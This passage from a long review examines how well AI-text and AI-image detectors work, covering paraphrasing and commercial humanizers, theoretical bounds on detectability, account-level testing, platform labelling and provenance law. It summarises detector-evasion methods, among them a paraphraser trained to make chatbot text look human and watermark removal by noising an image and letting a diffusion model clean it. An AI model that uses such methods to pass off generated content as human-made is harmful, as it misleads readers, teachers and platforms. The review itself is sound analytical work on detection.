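| RoBERTa | 0.990 | 0.991 | 0.962 |
| ELECTRA | 0.942 | 0.965 | 0.857 |
| DistilBERT | 0.990 | 0.951 | 0.857 |
| DeBERTa | 0.885 | 0.923 | 0.900 |

Baidya and colleagues write that light rewriting never reduced detectability, but their own results show that it did for DistilBERT on this question set. In the other nine of ten comparisons, light rewriting raised the AUC, which they suggest happened because the small rewriting model added its own patterns to ChatGPT's. Heavy rewriting lowered the AUC below its original level in eight of the ten comparisons, and both exceptions were DeBERTa. Most of the heavily rewritten texts still scored above 0.5. DistilBERT's detection rate at that threshold fell the most, from 99.5% to 67.5%.

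*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports a similar effect in experiments with Mistral, where rewriting often strengthened the AI signal. It attributes this to a more varied vocabulary.

The ARB dataset shows that the starting text matters too. Perrone and Romano had each model reword its own output as well as the human texts. These are the detection rates at a 1% false positive rate:

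| Detector | Written by AI | Written by AI, reworded by the same AI | Written by a person, reworded by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastDetectGPT | 91.2% | 78.3% | 30.8% |
| Binoculars | 93.5% | 83.0% | 15.1% |
| RADAR | 66.8% | 64.6% | 12.2% |

The middle column matters most for evasion. It shows that asking the same model to reword its answer does little to evade detection. The last column is relevant to someone who has AI reword another person's article, perhaps for a spam site. Perrone and Romano caution that the starting text may not account for the whole difference. The models also changed about 60% of the wording in human texts, compared with 35% in their own.

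Likelihood tests may do worse on text from newer generators. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, had two 2026 models reword 38 passages from US government agencies in a deliberately stereotypical AI style. Binoculars had an AUC of 0.37 at telling the rewrites from the originals, and FastDetectGPT had 0.39, so both usually ranked the AI version as more human than the original. Wang, Zhu and Chen don't know why, although they ruled out differences in line breaks.

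The same study shows that one rewrite can make AI text easier for one detector to identify and harder for another. On a larger set of 92 passages, rewriting by a second model trained to make AI text look human raised Binoculars' AUC from 0.54 to 0.65 but lowered Jev's from 0.94 to 0.86. Jev is a general-purpose decision model, and the researchers simply asked it who had written the text. It was the best detector in that comparison, but at a threshold of 0.5 it also classified 24% of the human originals as AI-written.

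Rewriting therefore replaces one style with another, whereas changing a pixel budget makes the same kind of alteration weaker or stronger. The detector's score depends on what it has learned about the new style.

### Tests on commercial detectors

Most of these detectors are research models, some years old. Commercial ones are harder to beat with off-the-shelf methods. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tried four existing attacks on the commercial detectors GPTZero and Pangram. Plain paraphrasing had almost no effect. Replacing letters with look-alikes raised Pangram's human score slightly and hardly affected GPTZero's.

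StealthRL, a paraphraser trained against open-source detectors, also failed, even though Shill and Nandi cite a result in which it reduced such detectors' average detection rate to 0.1%. Its success against downloadable detectors did not carry over here, much as perturbations often fail to transfer between families of image detectors. Of the four, only DIPPER made real progress.

Xu and colleagues then found a weakness that required no attack on the detectors. A base model is a language model trained only to continue text. Developers turn it into a chatbot with further training called instruction tuning. Xu and colleagues gave both versions of a Llama model the opening sentence of human-written passages and scored what the models wrote next. On average, GPTZero rated the base model's text 96.7% likely to be human-written, and Pangram rated it 98.8%. For the instruction-tuned version, the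 figures were 30.3% and 17.1%.

These detectors seem to respond largely to habits that models pick up in instruction tuning. A control experiment supports this, since the instruction-tuned model's output regained much of its human appearance after further training on ordinary web text. Shill and Nandi's results on older generators show a similar pattern. Binoculars separated ChatGPT's text from human text perfectly but did worse than chance on text sampled from the model MPT.

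Xu and colleagues used this to build a paraphraser. They collected human passages, had a chatbot reword each one, and trained a model to turn the reworded version back into the human original. The training didn't use either service's scores. They then applied the model up to ten times in a row to 256 AI-written passages. With each round, the passages' human scores rose on both services, but their meaning drifted.

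A language model rated how well each rewrite kept the meaning, but such ratings can miss changes to the facts. One published example rewrites a passage about a police force apologising for a sandcastle "crime scene". After ten rounds, both services gave it a human score of 100%, and the rating for meaning was still 9 out of 10. But the rewrite had moved a related incident from 2016 to November 2018 and had the police calling themselves "appalled", a word that isn't in the source.

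The method failed when the researchers trained one of OpenAI's models through the company's fine-tuning service. They suspect the service preserves the effects of instruction tuning but couldn't check. They also expect detectors to adapt. They report average scores rather than the share of texts that pass at a fixed threshold, so their results show the direction of the effect better than the number of texts a platform would miss.

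### Humanizers and what they do to the facts

Many people would probably use a "humanizer", a commercial service that rewrites AI text to get it past detectors. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested one called Undetectable AI in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*. They had a Gemini model either polish the abstracts of 642 published papers or write new ones from the articles. Before humanizing, the detectors Pangram and GPTZero missed about 3% and 15% of the new abstracts, respectively. After humanizing, both missed at least 96% of the polished and new abstracts combined.

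Wang and colleagues report a very different result for the same humanizer, Undetectable AI. They analysed a public leaderboard from October 2026 that tested 11 humanizers on 33 AI-written texts and scored the results with seven commercial detectors. Average human scores ranged from 0.96 for WriteHuman down to 0.13 for Undetectable AI. The texts were essays, emails and articles rather than abstracts, and the detectors, dates and settings may also have differed. Detector makers could have retrained on Undetectable AI's output since then, but neither study can show whether they did. A humanizer's success on one kind of text is a poor guide to its success on another.

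Karr and colleagues did not check whether the humanized abstracts kept their scientific meaning. Wang and colleagues used a program to check whether each rewrite contained the numbers, names and quoted phrases from its source text. Depending on the tool, 35 to 65% of the documents that contained such details had at least one changed or missing. Most of the changes were to quoted phrases, some of which were only sample wordings. For numbers and names alone, the range was 11 to 58%.

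Each of those percentages is based on about 20 documents, and an audit suggested that roughly one in six of the program's flags was wrong. The losses are still too common to ignore. WriteHuman, which evaded detectors best, changed or dropped 13 of 56 numbers and 8 of 23 names, although across all the tools, those that evaded detectors better did not reliably lose more details. A spammer may not care if a figure is wrong, but a student or a journalist would have to check every line.

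### What the detector makers report

Detector companies say they can catch up by retraining. Adam and colleagues, mostly GPTZero employees, describe adding rewritten text to the training data, including chatbot paraphrases, text translated through up to four languages in turn, DIPPER's output, examples from commercial humanizers and the results of their own white-box attacks. In *DAMAGE*, Masrour, Emi and Spero of Pangram examined 19 humanizers and paraphrasing tools. They found that many existing detectors missed the rewritten text, and report that a model trained on such text detected it with a low false positive rate.

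These are the makers' own results, and independent tests are less favourable. Thomas's *Detecting AI-Humanized Text*, a post on GPTZero's website, calls the service the best at identifying humanized text. Karr and colleagues' study, which appeared six months after GPTZero's paper, found that the service missed nearly all the text from one humanizer. For unaltered AI text, GPTZero's paper reports a detection rate above 97% in every genre tested, including abstracts, compared with about 85% for the newly written abstracts in Karr's test. Different generators and a different way of setting the threshold could explain part of that gap.

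Both accounts can be true if retraining works mainly against tools whose output the company has collected. DIPPER's results fit this explanation: it got past an earlier version of GPTZero at a high rate, but in Xu's 2026 test it evaded both services much less often than the new method did.

### How text compares with images

Evading a text detector takes less skill than evading an image detector. An image attacker who wants to use a perturbation has to choose surrogates and compute it, or find someone who has, while a person with AI text can paste it into a website. Developing a new method costs more, but a small group could still afford it. Xu and colleagues used about 300 hours of processor time and $200 of paid access to OpenAI's models for the whole project. The companies behind the two commercial services provided access for scoring the results, which would otherwise have cost about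 $11,000 at list prices, but an attacker would need only a small part of that testing.

An attacker who needs one particular item to pass a detector is better off with an image than with text. Perturbing an image adds noise but leaves the scene, the face and the caption unchanged. Rewriting text can change a date or a name without any visible sign, and repeated rewriting adds more such changes. The exception is text whose details nobody will check, such as a product review, because any fluent version will do.

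Another difference is that a larger image helps the attacker, whereas a longer text gives the detector more evidence, as in the watermark example, and gives the attacker more to disguise. This helps teachers and journal editors more than it helps social media platforms, where many posts are short. When Shill and Nandi cut texts to 50 words, FastDetectGPT's detection rate fell from 72% to 32% at a 1% false positive rate. RADAR's rose to 74%, but only because it also began to flag 61% of the human texts. Binoculars' performance, however, stayed stable.

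Retraining should be easier for text in one respect, because a humanizer or a paraphrasing model produces the kind of stable population that Gilmer and colleagues describe. A defender can buy a sample of its output and train on it. But an attacker who uses guided paraphrasing can respond by guiding it with a newer detector, just as an image attacker can recompute a perturbation.

But retraining on rewritten text carries a risk of flagging human work that retraining on perturbed images mostly doesn't, because many people have AI polish their writing and few add computed noise to their photographs. The more a detector learns to recognize AI wording in any form, the more of that polished writing it is likely to flag. In Karr's study, Pangram flagged 64 to 80% of human abstracts that Gemini had only polished, and GPTZero flagged 38 to 49%. GPTZero's paper describes a separate label for polished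 human text, which would help if the detector could reliably tell it from a paraphrase of AI text. That is difficult because both have AI wording and differ in who wrote the earlier version, which isn't part of the detector's input.

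## Is there a limit that no detector can pass?

Each failure described so far is specific to a particular detector, so a better one might avoid it. A 2023 argument applies to all possible detectors. If AI output becomes similar enough to human output, an item no longer contains the information needed to tell whether a person or an AI made it, and improving the detector can't help.

### Total variation distance

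The argument measures similarity by the total variation distance (TV) between two probability distributions, one for what people produce and one for what AI produces. Suppose there are only four possible replies to a post, with these invented probabilities:

| Reply | People | AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50% | 0.10 |
| B | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| C | 20% | 15% | 0.05 |
| D | 10% | 5% | 0.05 |

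TV is half the sum of the differences, which is 0.10 in this example. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when no reply could come from both. It is also the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of replies. Here, that set contains only A, with probabilities of 50% and 40%.

A detector built with full knowledge of the table would minimize its average error by flagging only A. It would catch half of the AI replies and wrongly flag 40% of the human ones, for an average error of 45% if both kinds are equally common. In general, the smallest possible average error is ½(1 − TV), as Schnell (2026) derives in *Who Wrote This?*.

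### The bound

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this into a limit on the AUC:

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The proof starts with the set of items that a detector flags at any given threshold. The probabilities of that set under the two distributions differ by at most TV, so the true positive rate is at most the false positive rate plus TV. On a plot of true positive rate against false positive rate, the detector's curve therefore cannot rise above a line that starts at height TV and climbs at 45 degrees until it reaches 1. The area above that line is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, so the area under the detector's curve is at most 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, which is the bound.

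| TV | Highest possible AUC | Most AI items caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

Even when the distributions of human and AI output overlap by only 11%, no detector that wrongly flags 1% of human items can catch more than 90% of AI items.

The best detector may also fall short of the bound. In the four-reply example, the best detector has an AUC of 0.57. At a 1% false positive rate, it flags one in forty of the A replies at random and catches 1.25% of the AI replies. But Sadasivan and colleagues show that for any human distribution, there is an AI distribution for which the best detector reaches the bound exactly, so TV alone cannot give a tighter limit.

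### From the bound to impossibility

The bound does not say how large TV is. To conclude that reliable detection is impossible, or soon will be, one needs several premises:

1. No detector can beat the bound.
2. TV falls as language models improve, or when someone paraphrases their output to resemble human writing.
3. It falls so far that the bound rules out useful detection.
4. The detector has to judge each item separately.

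The first premise is a theorem, though there is one technical objection to it. Language models choose words with pseudorandom numbers, calculated from a starting value called a seed. A model can therefore produce only as many texts as there are seeds, and a person is very unlikely to write one of them, so strictly speaking TV is almost 1. Sadasivan and colleagues reply that no detector could exploit this in a reasonable time without knowing the seed. They prove that the bound still holds for any efficient detector, with a negligible correction.

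The researchers describe the second premise as an assumption and support it with two experiments. In one, small neural networks learned an artificial language of three-word sequences, and the larger networks came closer to its true distribution. In the other, they compared the output of four sizes of GPT-2 with web text. There are far too many possible texts to estimate TV over whole texts, so they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups. The distance fell as the models grew. But grouping words can only lower the measured distance, so the true distances may be much larger.

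GPT-2 was also a base model, and Xu and colleagues found that commercial detectors rate base models' text as far more human than chatbots' text. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compares writing styles without using detectors and reports a similar result. A Llama base model came closest to human English overall, and the oldest base model also did very well. A more capable chatbot therefore doesn't necessarily write more like a human.

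*Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) makes the stronger claim that convergence is the goal of training and that detection is only "a transient phenomenon". It cites Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(D/2), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch that the first stage of training reduces. For the inequality to guarantee a TV of 0.1, D must be at most 0.02 for the whole text, or an average of 0.0001 per word in a 200-word text. TV could be small even if D is larger, but the inequality gives no reason to expect convergence soon.

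### How far apart are they now?

Nobody has measured TV for whole texts from current models, but it must be at least as large as any detector's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. For FastDetectGPT in Perrone and Romano's tests, that difference was about 0.90 on newly written AI texts and 0.30 on human texts reworded by AI. A detector's failure doesn't set an upper limit on TV, because the guided paraphrases that nearly all of Cheng and colleagues' detectors missed may be close to human writing, or may differ from it in ways those detectors don't measure.

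The difference between AI and human text on a single feature also gives a minimum for how much they differ overall. *Relational Over-Regularization* (2026) measured how much the transitions between sentences vary within a text. On this feature, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions for AI and human text was 0.65 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 0.24 for GPT-5. The paper's detector missed 62% of GPT-5's texts, compared with at most 20% for any other generator it hadn't trained on. It had learned to treat more variation as a sign of AI text, but GPT-5's transitions varied slightly less than people's. The small gap explains why this detector failed, but GPT-5's text may still differ from human text in other ways.

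The second premise is more plausible when someone trains a model to imitate particular people. In *When Detection Fails* (2025), a study of social media posts, classifiers could detect nearly all posts that standard chat models wrote from only a topic. Training GPT-4o further on human posts cut classification accuracy by almost 30 percentage points, and human judges' accuracy fell from 61% to 54%. The remaining distance could still be large. For example, 70% accuracy on equal numbers of human and AI posts would imply a TV of at least 0.4.

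*On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, repeated rewriting can bring AI text within any chosen total variation distance of a target human distribution. The number of rewrites grows with the logarithm of the required precision. Reducing the distance from 0.1 to 0.01 roughly doubles the number of rewrites, but takes a hundred times as many human samples to calibrate the process. The theorem shows that such a rewriter could exist, but doesn't measure how close any current paraphraser comes.

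Human writing also has no single distribution for AI text to converge on. Schnell points out that schoolchildren, novelists and people writing in a second language all write differently, and that AI output varies with the model and the prompt. TV can therefore be large for people on average but small for one group. A detector must then either miss AI text that resembles that group's writing or wrongly flag the group's own writing. Schnell cites a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. A later study found near-perfect detection and no such bias with detectors built for one standardized exam. So the problem may be solvable in a narrow setting, but a platform receives writing from all these groups.

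The evidence therefore doesn't support the third premise for ordinary chatbot output, where TV is often large. The premise is more plausible for heavily edited text, imitations of particular people and very short posts.

### Why perturbation attacks are a different problem

The bound applies to images too. *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (2025) proves that if generated and real images had exactly the same distribution, no detector could do better than always guessing the more common class. It also notes that some detector can do better if the distributions differ at all.

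Adversarial perturbations can fool a detector without making the distributions of fakes and photographs similar. Carlini and Farid's lowest-bit attack pushed the Wang detector's AUC almost to 0. If the fakes had become indistinguishable from photographs, the AUC would have been about 0.5, and no detector could have told them apart. Reversing the detector's scores would give an AUC of 0.9995, and the bound then implies a TV of at least 0.97 between the altered fakes and the photographs. The attack therefore left ample evidence in the images, but the detector misread it, and a better detector could in principle have caught the fakes.

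Requiring a detector to be robust imposes a further limit. *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* (Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues, 2023) considers a detector that must give the same answer at least 99% of the time after someone adds random noise to its internal representation of an image. The noise makes real and fake images harder to tell apart. How much harder depends on the distance between them, which is the average amount by which one would have to move the fakes' representations to match those of real images. If this distance equals the standard deviation of the noise, the paper's theorem limits the AUC to about 0.83, and at twice the distance the limit is 0.97. A better representation could increase the distance and so raise the limit. In the paper's experiments with face-swap detectors, AUC fell as tolerance to noise rose.

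Bhagoji (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, shows how to calculate the minimum error that any classifier could achieve when an attacker can change each image by up to a fixed amount. If a change that small can turn a fake into an image that a camera could have taken, no classifier can tell the two apart. Bhagoji used the method to study how far robustly trained networks fall short of this minimum on standard sets of small images. Nobody has established the minimum for AI-image detectors, so their failures under attack cannot show that they have reached it.

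### Many items from one source

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) challenges the fourth premise, that the detector sees one item at a time. Its example is a Twitter account that may be a bot. Each post may reveal almost nothing, but a platform can collect many of them. The paper shows that the total variation distance between the distributions of n independent human items and n independent AI items approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows, if the human and AI distributions differ.

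In the four-reply example, suppose the detector counts how often an account uses reply A. A person is expected to use it in 40% of posts and the AI in 50%. These are approximate results for accounts that are entirely human or entirely AI:

| Independent posts | Average error, threshold halfway between | AI accounts caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 1.25% |
| 100 | 16% | 39% |
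| 200 | 8% | 71% |
| 400 | 2% | 96% |

A number of items proportional to 1/TV² is enough, so halving TV roughly quadruples that number. Some differences can be detected with far fewer. If 10% of the AI's posts contained a phrase that no person ever used, TV would again be 0.1, but 44 posts per account would be enough to identify 99% of AI accounts with no false positives.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on news and Wikipedia passages. A simple classifier's AUC rose from 0.73 with one passage to 0.97 with two from the same source. If the scores followed a bell curve, adding two independent ones would raise the AUC only to about 0.81, so the classifier for pairs was probably better in some other way too. It is credible that a second passage helps, but the size of this gain is a poor guide to how much a second post would help.

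Sadasivan and colleagues object that real items are rarely independent and that a person may write some of a bot's posts. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) accounts for dependence between the words of a text by counting n words as only ρn independent words, with ρ between 0 and 1. If the same applied to posts and ρ were 0.25, 400 posts would count as 100 independent posts, and the detection rate in the table would drop from 96% to 39%.

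Dependence between posts can also limit the evidence they provide. If the scores of any two posts from an account have a correlation of r, then n posts provide as much evidence as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, which never exceeds 1/r. At a correlation of 0.02, a million posts provide less evidence than 50 independent ones. Chakraborty and colleagues have a second theorem, which shows that detection is still possible for dependent text whenever TV is above 0. But it assumes that the text divides into groups of sentences that are independent of one another, whereas an author's habits affect everything they write. In this example, someone who happens to use reply A half the time looks just like the AI, and collecting more posts only increases the detector's confidence in the wrong classification.

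Mixing human and AI posts makes an account harder to detect. If a share α of its posts is human and the rest is AI, the distance per post shrinks to (1 − α) × TV, and the number of posts needed for detection grows by a factor of 1/(1 − α)². That factor is four if half the posts are human and a hundred if 90% are. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) derives error bounds with the same dependence on α.

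### One post or a whole account

A platform judging a single post can get around the bound only by finding more evidence about that post. Judging an account provides more evidence but needs a different procedure, because false positives accumulate if the platform flags an account as soon as one of its posts is flagged. With a 1% false positive rate per post and independent errors, that rule would wrongly flag 63% of human accounts after 100 posts and over 99% after 500.

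Chen and Wang (2024), in *Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting*, offer a method that controls this error. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1. For each new text from the account, it also draws a text known to be human, scores both with an ordinary detector, and updates the stake:

new stake = old stake × (1 + θ × (score of the account's text − score of the human text))

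The method sets the bet θ using only earlier scores, and it flags the account if the stake reaches 100. If the account's average score matches that of the human texts, no betting strategy can make the stake grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. If the averages differ, the stake eventually grows enough to flag the account. The platform can therefore check after every post without raising the chance of a false flag above 1%.

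In tests on real and AI-written news about the 2024 Olympics, the best versions of the method identified an AI source after about 100 texts on average. These versions used a figure, known in advance, for how much the scores of two human news collections differed. When the method had to estimate such figures from a few texts, most versions needed around 300 texts to identify an AI source, and some exceeded the false positive rate that the method is meant to guarantee.

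That advance knowledge matters because people differ. Chen and Wang allow human authors to differ by a set amount, and the guarantee holds only for accounts within that allowance. A wider allowance protects more unusual writers but delays detection, and an AI account whose average falls inside it may never be flagged.

Account-level detection therefore suits persistent bots that post a lot of unedited AI text. An operator can weaken it by spreading 1,000 posts over 100 accounts, which leaves only ten per account, unless the platform can link the accounts. Account-level detection also does little against a single deepfake from an account that otherwise posts genuine material, because even a correct judgement about the account would not show which item is fake.

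## Which detection systems do platforms run, and have similar ones been evaded?

Most of the attacks described so far target classifiers. Platforms run classifiers too, but they also ask uploaders whether they used AI and look for provenance marks that a generator left in the file. An uploader who wants to avoid a label needs a perturbation only if a classifier would otherwise flag the file. Companies disclose more about declarations and marks than about their classifiers, so any comparison with research detectors is partly indirect.

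### What four companies say they use

The table summarizes what YouTube, Meta, TikTok and Pinterest have disclosed about finding AI content in ordinary posts. C2PA metadata is a signed record of how a file was made.

| Platform | Uploader's declaration | Provenance marks | Classifier for AI content |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Required for realistic content | C2PA metadata | Yes |
| Meta | Required for realistic video and audio, but not for images | Metadata in still images | Not for automatic labels, as of March 2026 |
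| TikTok | Required for realistic content | C2PA metadata and TikTok's own watermark | Yes |
| Pinterest | Not the basis for labels | Image metadata | Yes, for images |

YouTube combines all three methods. Creators must declare realistic scenes that they made or meaningfully changed with AI, and AI-generated music if it is the main focus of a video. According to YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, the company may also label a video if it came from YouTube's own AI tools, if it carries C2PA metadata, or if YouTube's internal systems classify it as AI-made. YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* says that the company began automatic detection in May 2026, and labels a video if its systems detect significant photorealistic AI use and the creator has not said whether they used AI.

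On YouTube, a creator who disagrees with the classifier can usually remove its label by answering "No" to the question about AI use. The label is permanent if it came from YouTube's own tools, C2PA metadata or a manual review. A creator willing to lie therefore doesn't have to fool the classifier, although YouTube may penalize people who consistently fail to disclose.

Meta's automatic AI labels relied on metadata, not a classifier, when the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, examined them in March 2026. The Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026) explains that Meta could automatically label only still images, using the metadata that many generators embed. Video and audio normally got the standard label only if the uploader disclosed the use of AI. Meta acknowledges on its help page that some AI content lacks the information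 needed to identify it.

An attacker would not have needed a computed perturbation to evade that system, because it did not label fake images without metadata or fake videos without a declaration. Meta took a similar approach to advertisements made with other companies' AI tools, announcing that it would detect them through "industry-standard signals" (Meta, 2025).

Meta has released a research demo that checks whether an image came from its own AI, and Khaled Mansour, a co-chair of the Oversight Board, reports that the company is exploring better detection tools. His *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* describes Meta's reply of 8 May 2026 to the Board's seven recommendations. Meta said it had partly implemented three of them, and it declined to write a separate set of rules for AI-generated content.

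TikTok requires people to label realistic AI content and also uses its own detection models, according to its *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025). Pinterest depends on classifiers more than the others do. Its *Introducing Gen AI Labels* (2025) announced a label for images that the company detects as possibly made or modified with AI. In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, Pinterest says it reads an image's metadata but has also built classifiers for AI content that "doesn't have obvious markers". Such images have neither a declaration nor a mark, so Pinterest must rely on the classifier alone. Of the four systems, Pinterest's most resembles the research setting.

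YouTube and TikTok announced their classifiers without disclosing an architecture, a threshold or an error rate. Outsiders therefore can't tell how accurate the detectors are, or whether they belong to a family in which attacks made for one model transfer easily to others, such as small classifiers built on CLIP.

All of these labelling rules concern images, video and sound. YouTube exempts AI help with scripts, titles and outlines, and none of the four companies describes a classifier for AI-written posts or comments, though they may use one against spam without disclosing it. Based on the public evidence, the weaknesses of text detectors matter more to schools and journals than to these four platforms.

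### What a flag leads to

Platforms usually label flagged content. On YouTube, a label alone does not affect whether YouTube recommends a video or lets it earn money. Creators who repeatedly hide their use of AI risk further penalties, including removal of their videos and suspension from the programme that pays them. YouTube also has separate rules on low-quality AI videos, under which some creators lose their payments. *YouTube explains its AI slop policy* (McClure, 2026) covers these rules.

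An AI label can reduce an item's reach if viewers choose to see less AI content. In November 2025, TikTok said it would start testing a setting that lets people choose how much AI content appears in their feeds, and Pinterest lets users hide AI-related content or see less of it. When viewers use these settings, a human artist whose work is wrongly labeled loses part of their audience. 404 Media's *Pinterest is drowning in a sea of AI slop and auto moderation* mentions one user's struggle to get an "AI modified" label removed.

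Meta has two stronger labels, "High Risk" and "High Risk AI", for content that could seriously mislead the public on an important matter. Only its in-house policy teams can apply them, after a human review. The Board's case suggests that few posts reach that stage.

On 15 June 2025, two days into the war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page with 161,000 followers posted an AI-generated video of wrecked buildings, with text that placed them in Haifa. The video got more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it, but Meta's automated systems did not prioritize it for human review. A misinformation classifier sent it to outside fact-checkers the day it was posted, but they never reviewed it. This was not unusual, because Meta flags more potential misinformation than they can check.

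Meta's policy team examined the video only after the Board selected the case, and concluded that too much time had passed for a label to be relevant. The Board disagreed and ruled that the video should have had a "High Risk AI" label. By then the video was offline, because the Board's questions had led Meta to investigate the page's administrators and disable three accounts for fake engagement and inauthentic behaviour.

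The uploader didn't declare the video as AI content and didn't need to evade an AI-content classifier. The one classifier known to have flagged the video was designed to detect misinformation. A better AI-content classifier could have added the standard label automatically, but anything stronger was limited by the number of people available to check. This is a single case, chosen because something had gone wrong, so it can't show how often such failures happen.

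### How much AI content gets a label

Companies publish large totals for labelled content. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports that during 29 days of October 2024, users saw labels on over 360 million items on Facebook and over 330 million on Instagram. In November 2025, TikTok reported a total of 1.3 billion labelled videos, and ChannelX (2026) reported more than 3 billion by July 2026.

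These totals can't be used to work out what share of AI content gets a label, because nobody knows how much AI content there was. TikTok's total more than doubled in about eight months, which could mean that its labelling improved, that people posted far more AI videos, or both. The totals also combine labels from different methods. C2PA, the industry body behind the metadata standard, attributes TikTok's 3 billion labels to metadata, watermarks, creator education and labelling tools, and does not list classifiers. TikTok included its detection models in an earlier announcement but did not give a separate count for them.

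An audit could post items known to be AI-made and measure what share of them the platform labels. The Oversight Board links to an investigation of the labelling problem by the publication Indicator and expresses concern at reports that Meta labels only part of the output of its own AI tools. That output should be the easiest to label, since Meta controls both the generator and the platform and could mark every file as it creates it. The Board called the existing ways of labelling AI video "neither robust nor comprehensive enough" for the amount of such content and the speed at which it spreads.

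An audit of this kind would also have to separate marked files from unmarked ones. A platform might label nearly every file with intact metadata and almost no others, so the overall percentage would depend mainly on which generators the auditors used.

### What provenance marks can and cannot establish

SynthID is Google's invisible watermark. The AI generator makes small changes to the pixels or sound, in a pattern that matching software can later find. Google says it has watermarked more than 100 billion images and videos (Tarre, 2026, *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome*).

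C2PA's mark, called Content Credentials, is metadata stored with the file. It records the file's origin and edits, and a cryptographic signature lets software check whether anyone has altered the record. Cameras and ordinary editing programs can also add Content Credentials, so their presence doesn't by itself mean that AI made the file.

Metadata is easy to lose because it is separate from the picture. A screenshot copies only the pixels, and many programs discard metadata when they save a file. TikTok acknowledges that metadata labels may disappear when people edit a video elsewhere or upload it again. It therefore began adding an invisible watermark that only TikTok can read to videos from its own AI tools and to uploads that arrive with Content Credentials. This helps with later copies of those videos, but not with files that lost their metadata before they first reached TikTok.

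A watermark in the pixels can survive a screenshot, but a determined person may still be able to remove it. Saberi and colleagues, whose study set a limit on robust detectors, also attacked several image watermarks. They removed subtle watermarks by adding noise to a picture and letting a diffusion model clean it up, and they removed stronger ones with a different attack. They did not test SynthID, so their results don't show how easily someone could remove it. As described earlier, paraphrasing weakens text watermarks.

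Attackers often don't need to remove a mark. Mavali and colleagues point out that they can use a custom generator that doesn't add one. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can do the same by switching off any marking its software includes.

Tools that read marks therefore give useful positive results but weak negative ones. Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public in October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, reports that it covers four companies. Bell (2026), in *Google's AI detection website is now available*, names Google, OpenAI and Apple. Rijo notes that Google bars bulk queries and that a scan that finds no mark can't prove a person made the file.

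YouTube's newest tool, Verify AI, has the same limit. Launched in early December 2026, it lets anyone with a Google account check a YouTube video by pasting in a link. It looks for SynthID watermarks and C2PA metadata, and if it finds neither, it gives no verdict on whether the video is authentic (Hesse, 2026, *YouTube startet Tool zur Erkennung KI-generierter Videos*). This avoids the false reassurance of a "verified real" badge. Verify AI is not an AI-content classifier, so a perturbation computed to fool classifiers would not affect its result unless it happened to damage the watermark.

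### What the law asks of platforms

Legal duties affect which of these methods platforms choose. The European Union and California mainly promote provenance marks, while China and India also push platforms to look for AI content that nobody has marked or declared.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act became binding on 2 August 2026. It requires companies that provide AI generators to mark their output in a form that software can read, and people who use AI professionally to make deepfakes to disclose that the content is AI-made. These duties apply to Meta and Google because they run generators. Hosting other people's uploads does not by itself make a platform subject to them, and people who post deepfakes for non-professional reasons are not covered.

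A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms, as hosts, to reduce the systemic risks that their services create. Article 35 lists prominent labels on deepfakes among the measures they may take, so platforms can choose their own detection method.

The AI Act also has a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling. Five days before Article 50 became binding, Meta announced that it was signing the code, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces 3 turnover fines in 5 days*. In the company's statement, *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Reinisch (2026) warned that a growing variety of labels and disclosures could overwhelm people.

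California's governor signed AB 853 in October 2025. As enacted, the law will require platforms with more than two million monthly users to check whether a file contains provenance data in a widely adopted standard format, and to show users what the data reveals. Platforms also may not knowingly strip out that data, as far as this is technically feasible. These duties begin on 1 January 2027. The law does not require a classifier, so a platform could comply without being able to tell users anything about a fake without provenance data.

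China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, go further. They set out three levels of certainty for platforms:

- If the metadata identifies a file as AI-generated, the platform must label it as such.
- If there is no such metadata but the uploader declares the use of AI, the platform must label the file as possibly AI-generated.
- If there is neither, but the platform detects a visible AI label or other traces of generation, it must label the file as suspected AI-generated.

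Classifiers are used at the third level, where the wording of the label shows viewers that the evidence is weaker. The measures cover text as well as images, audio and video. They also prohibit maliciously removing, altering or forging the marks, and supplying tools to do so.

India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026. Large social media companies must ask users whether their audio or visual content is synthetic, then use technical measures, such as automated tools, to check the answer. By contrast, YouTube usually accepts a creator's word when they contest an automatic label. Checking files for marks that identify synthetic content can expose some false declarations, but for unmarked files, platforms have to rely mostly on classifiers or human reviewers.

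Neither the Chinese measures nor the Indian rules set a minimum accuracy for such tools. A platform can be under pressure to run a classifier before anyone has shown that it works on the platform's uploads or resists an attack.

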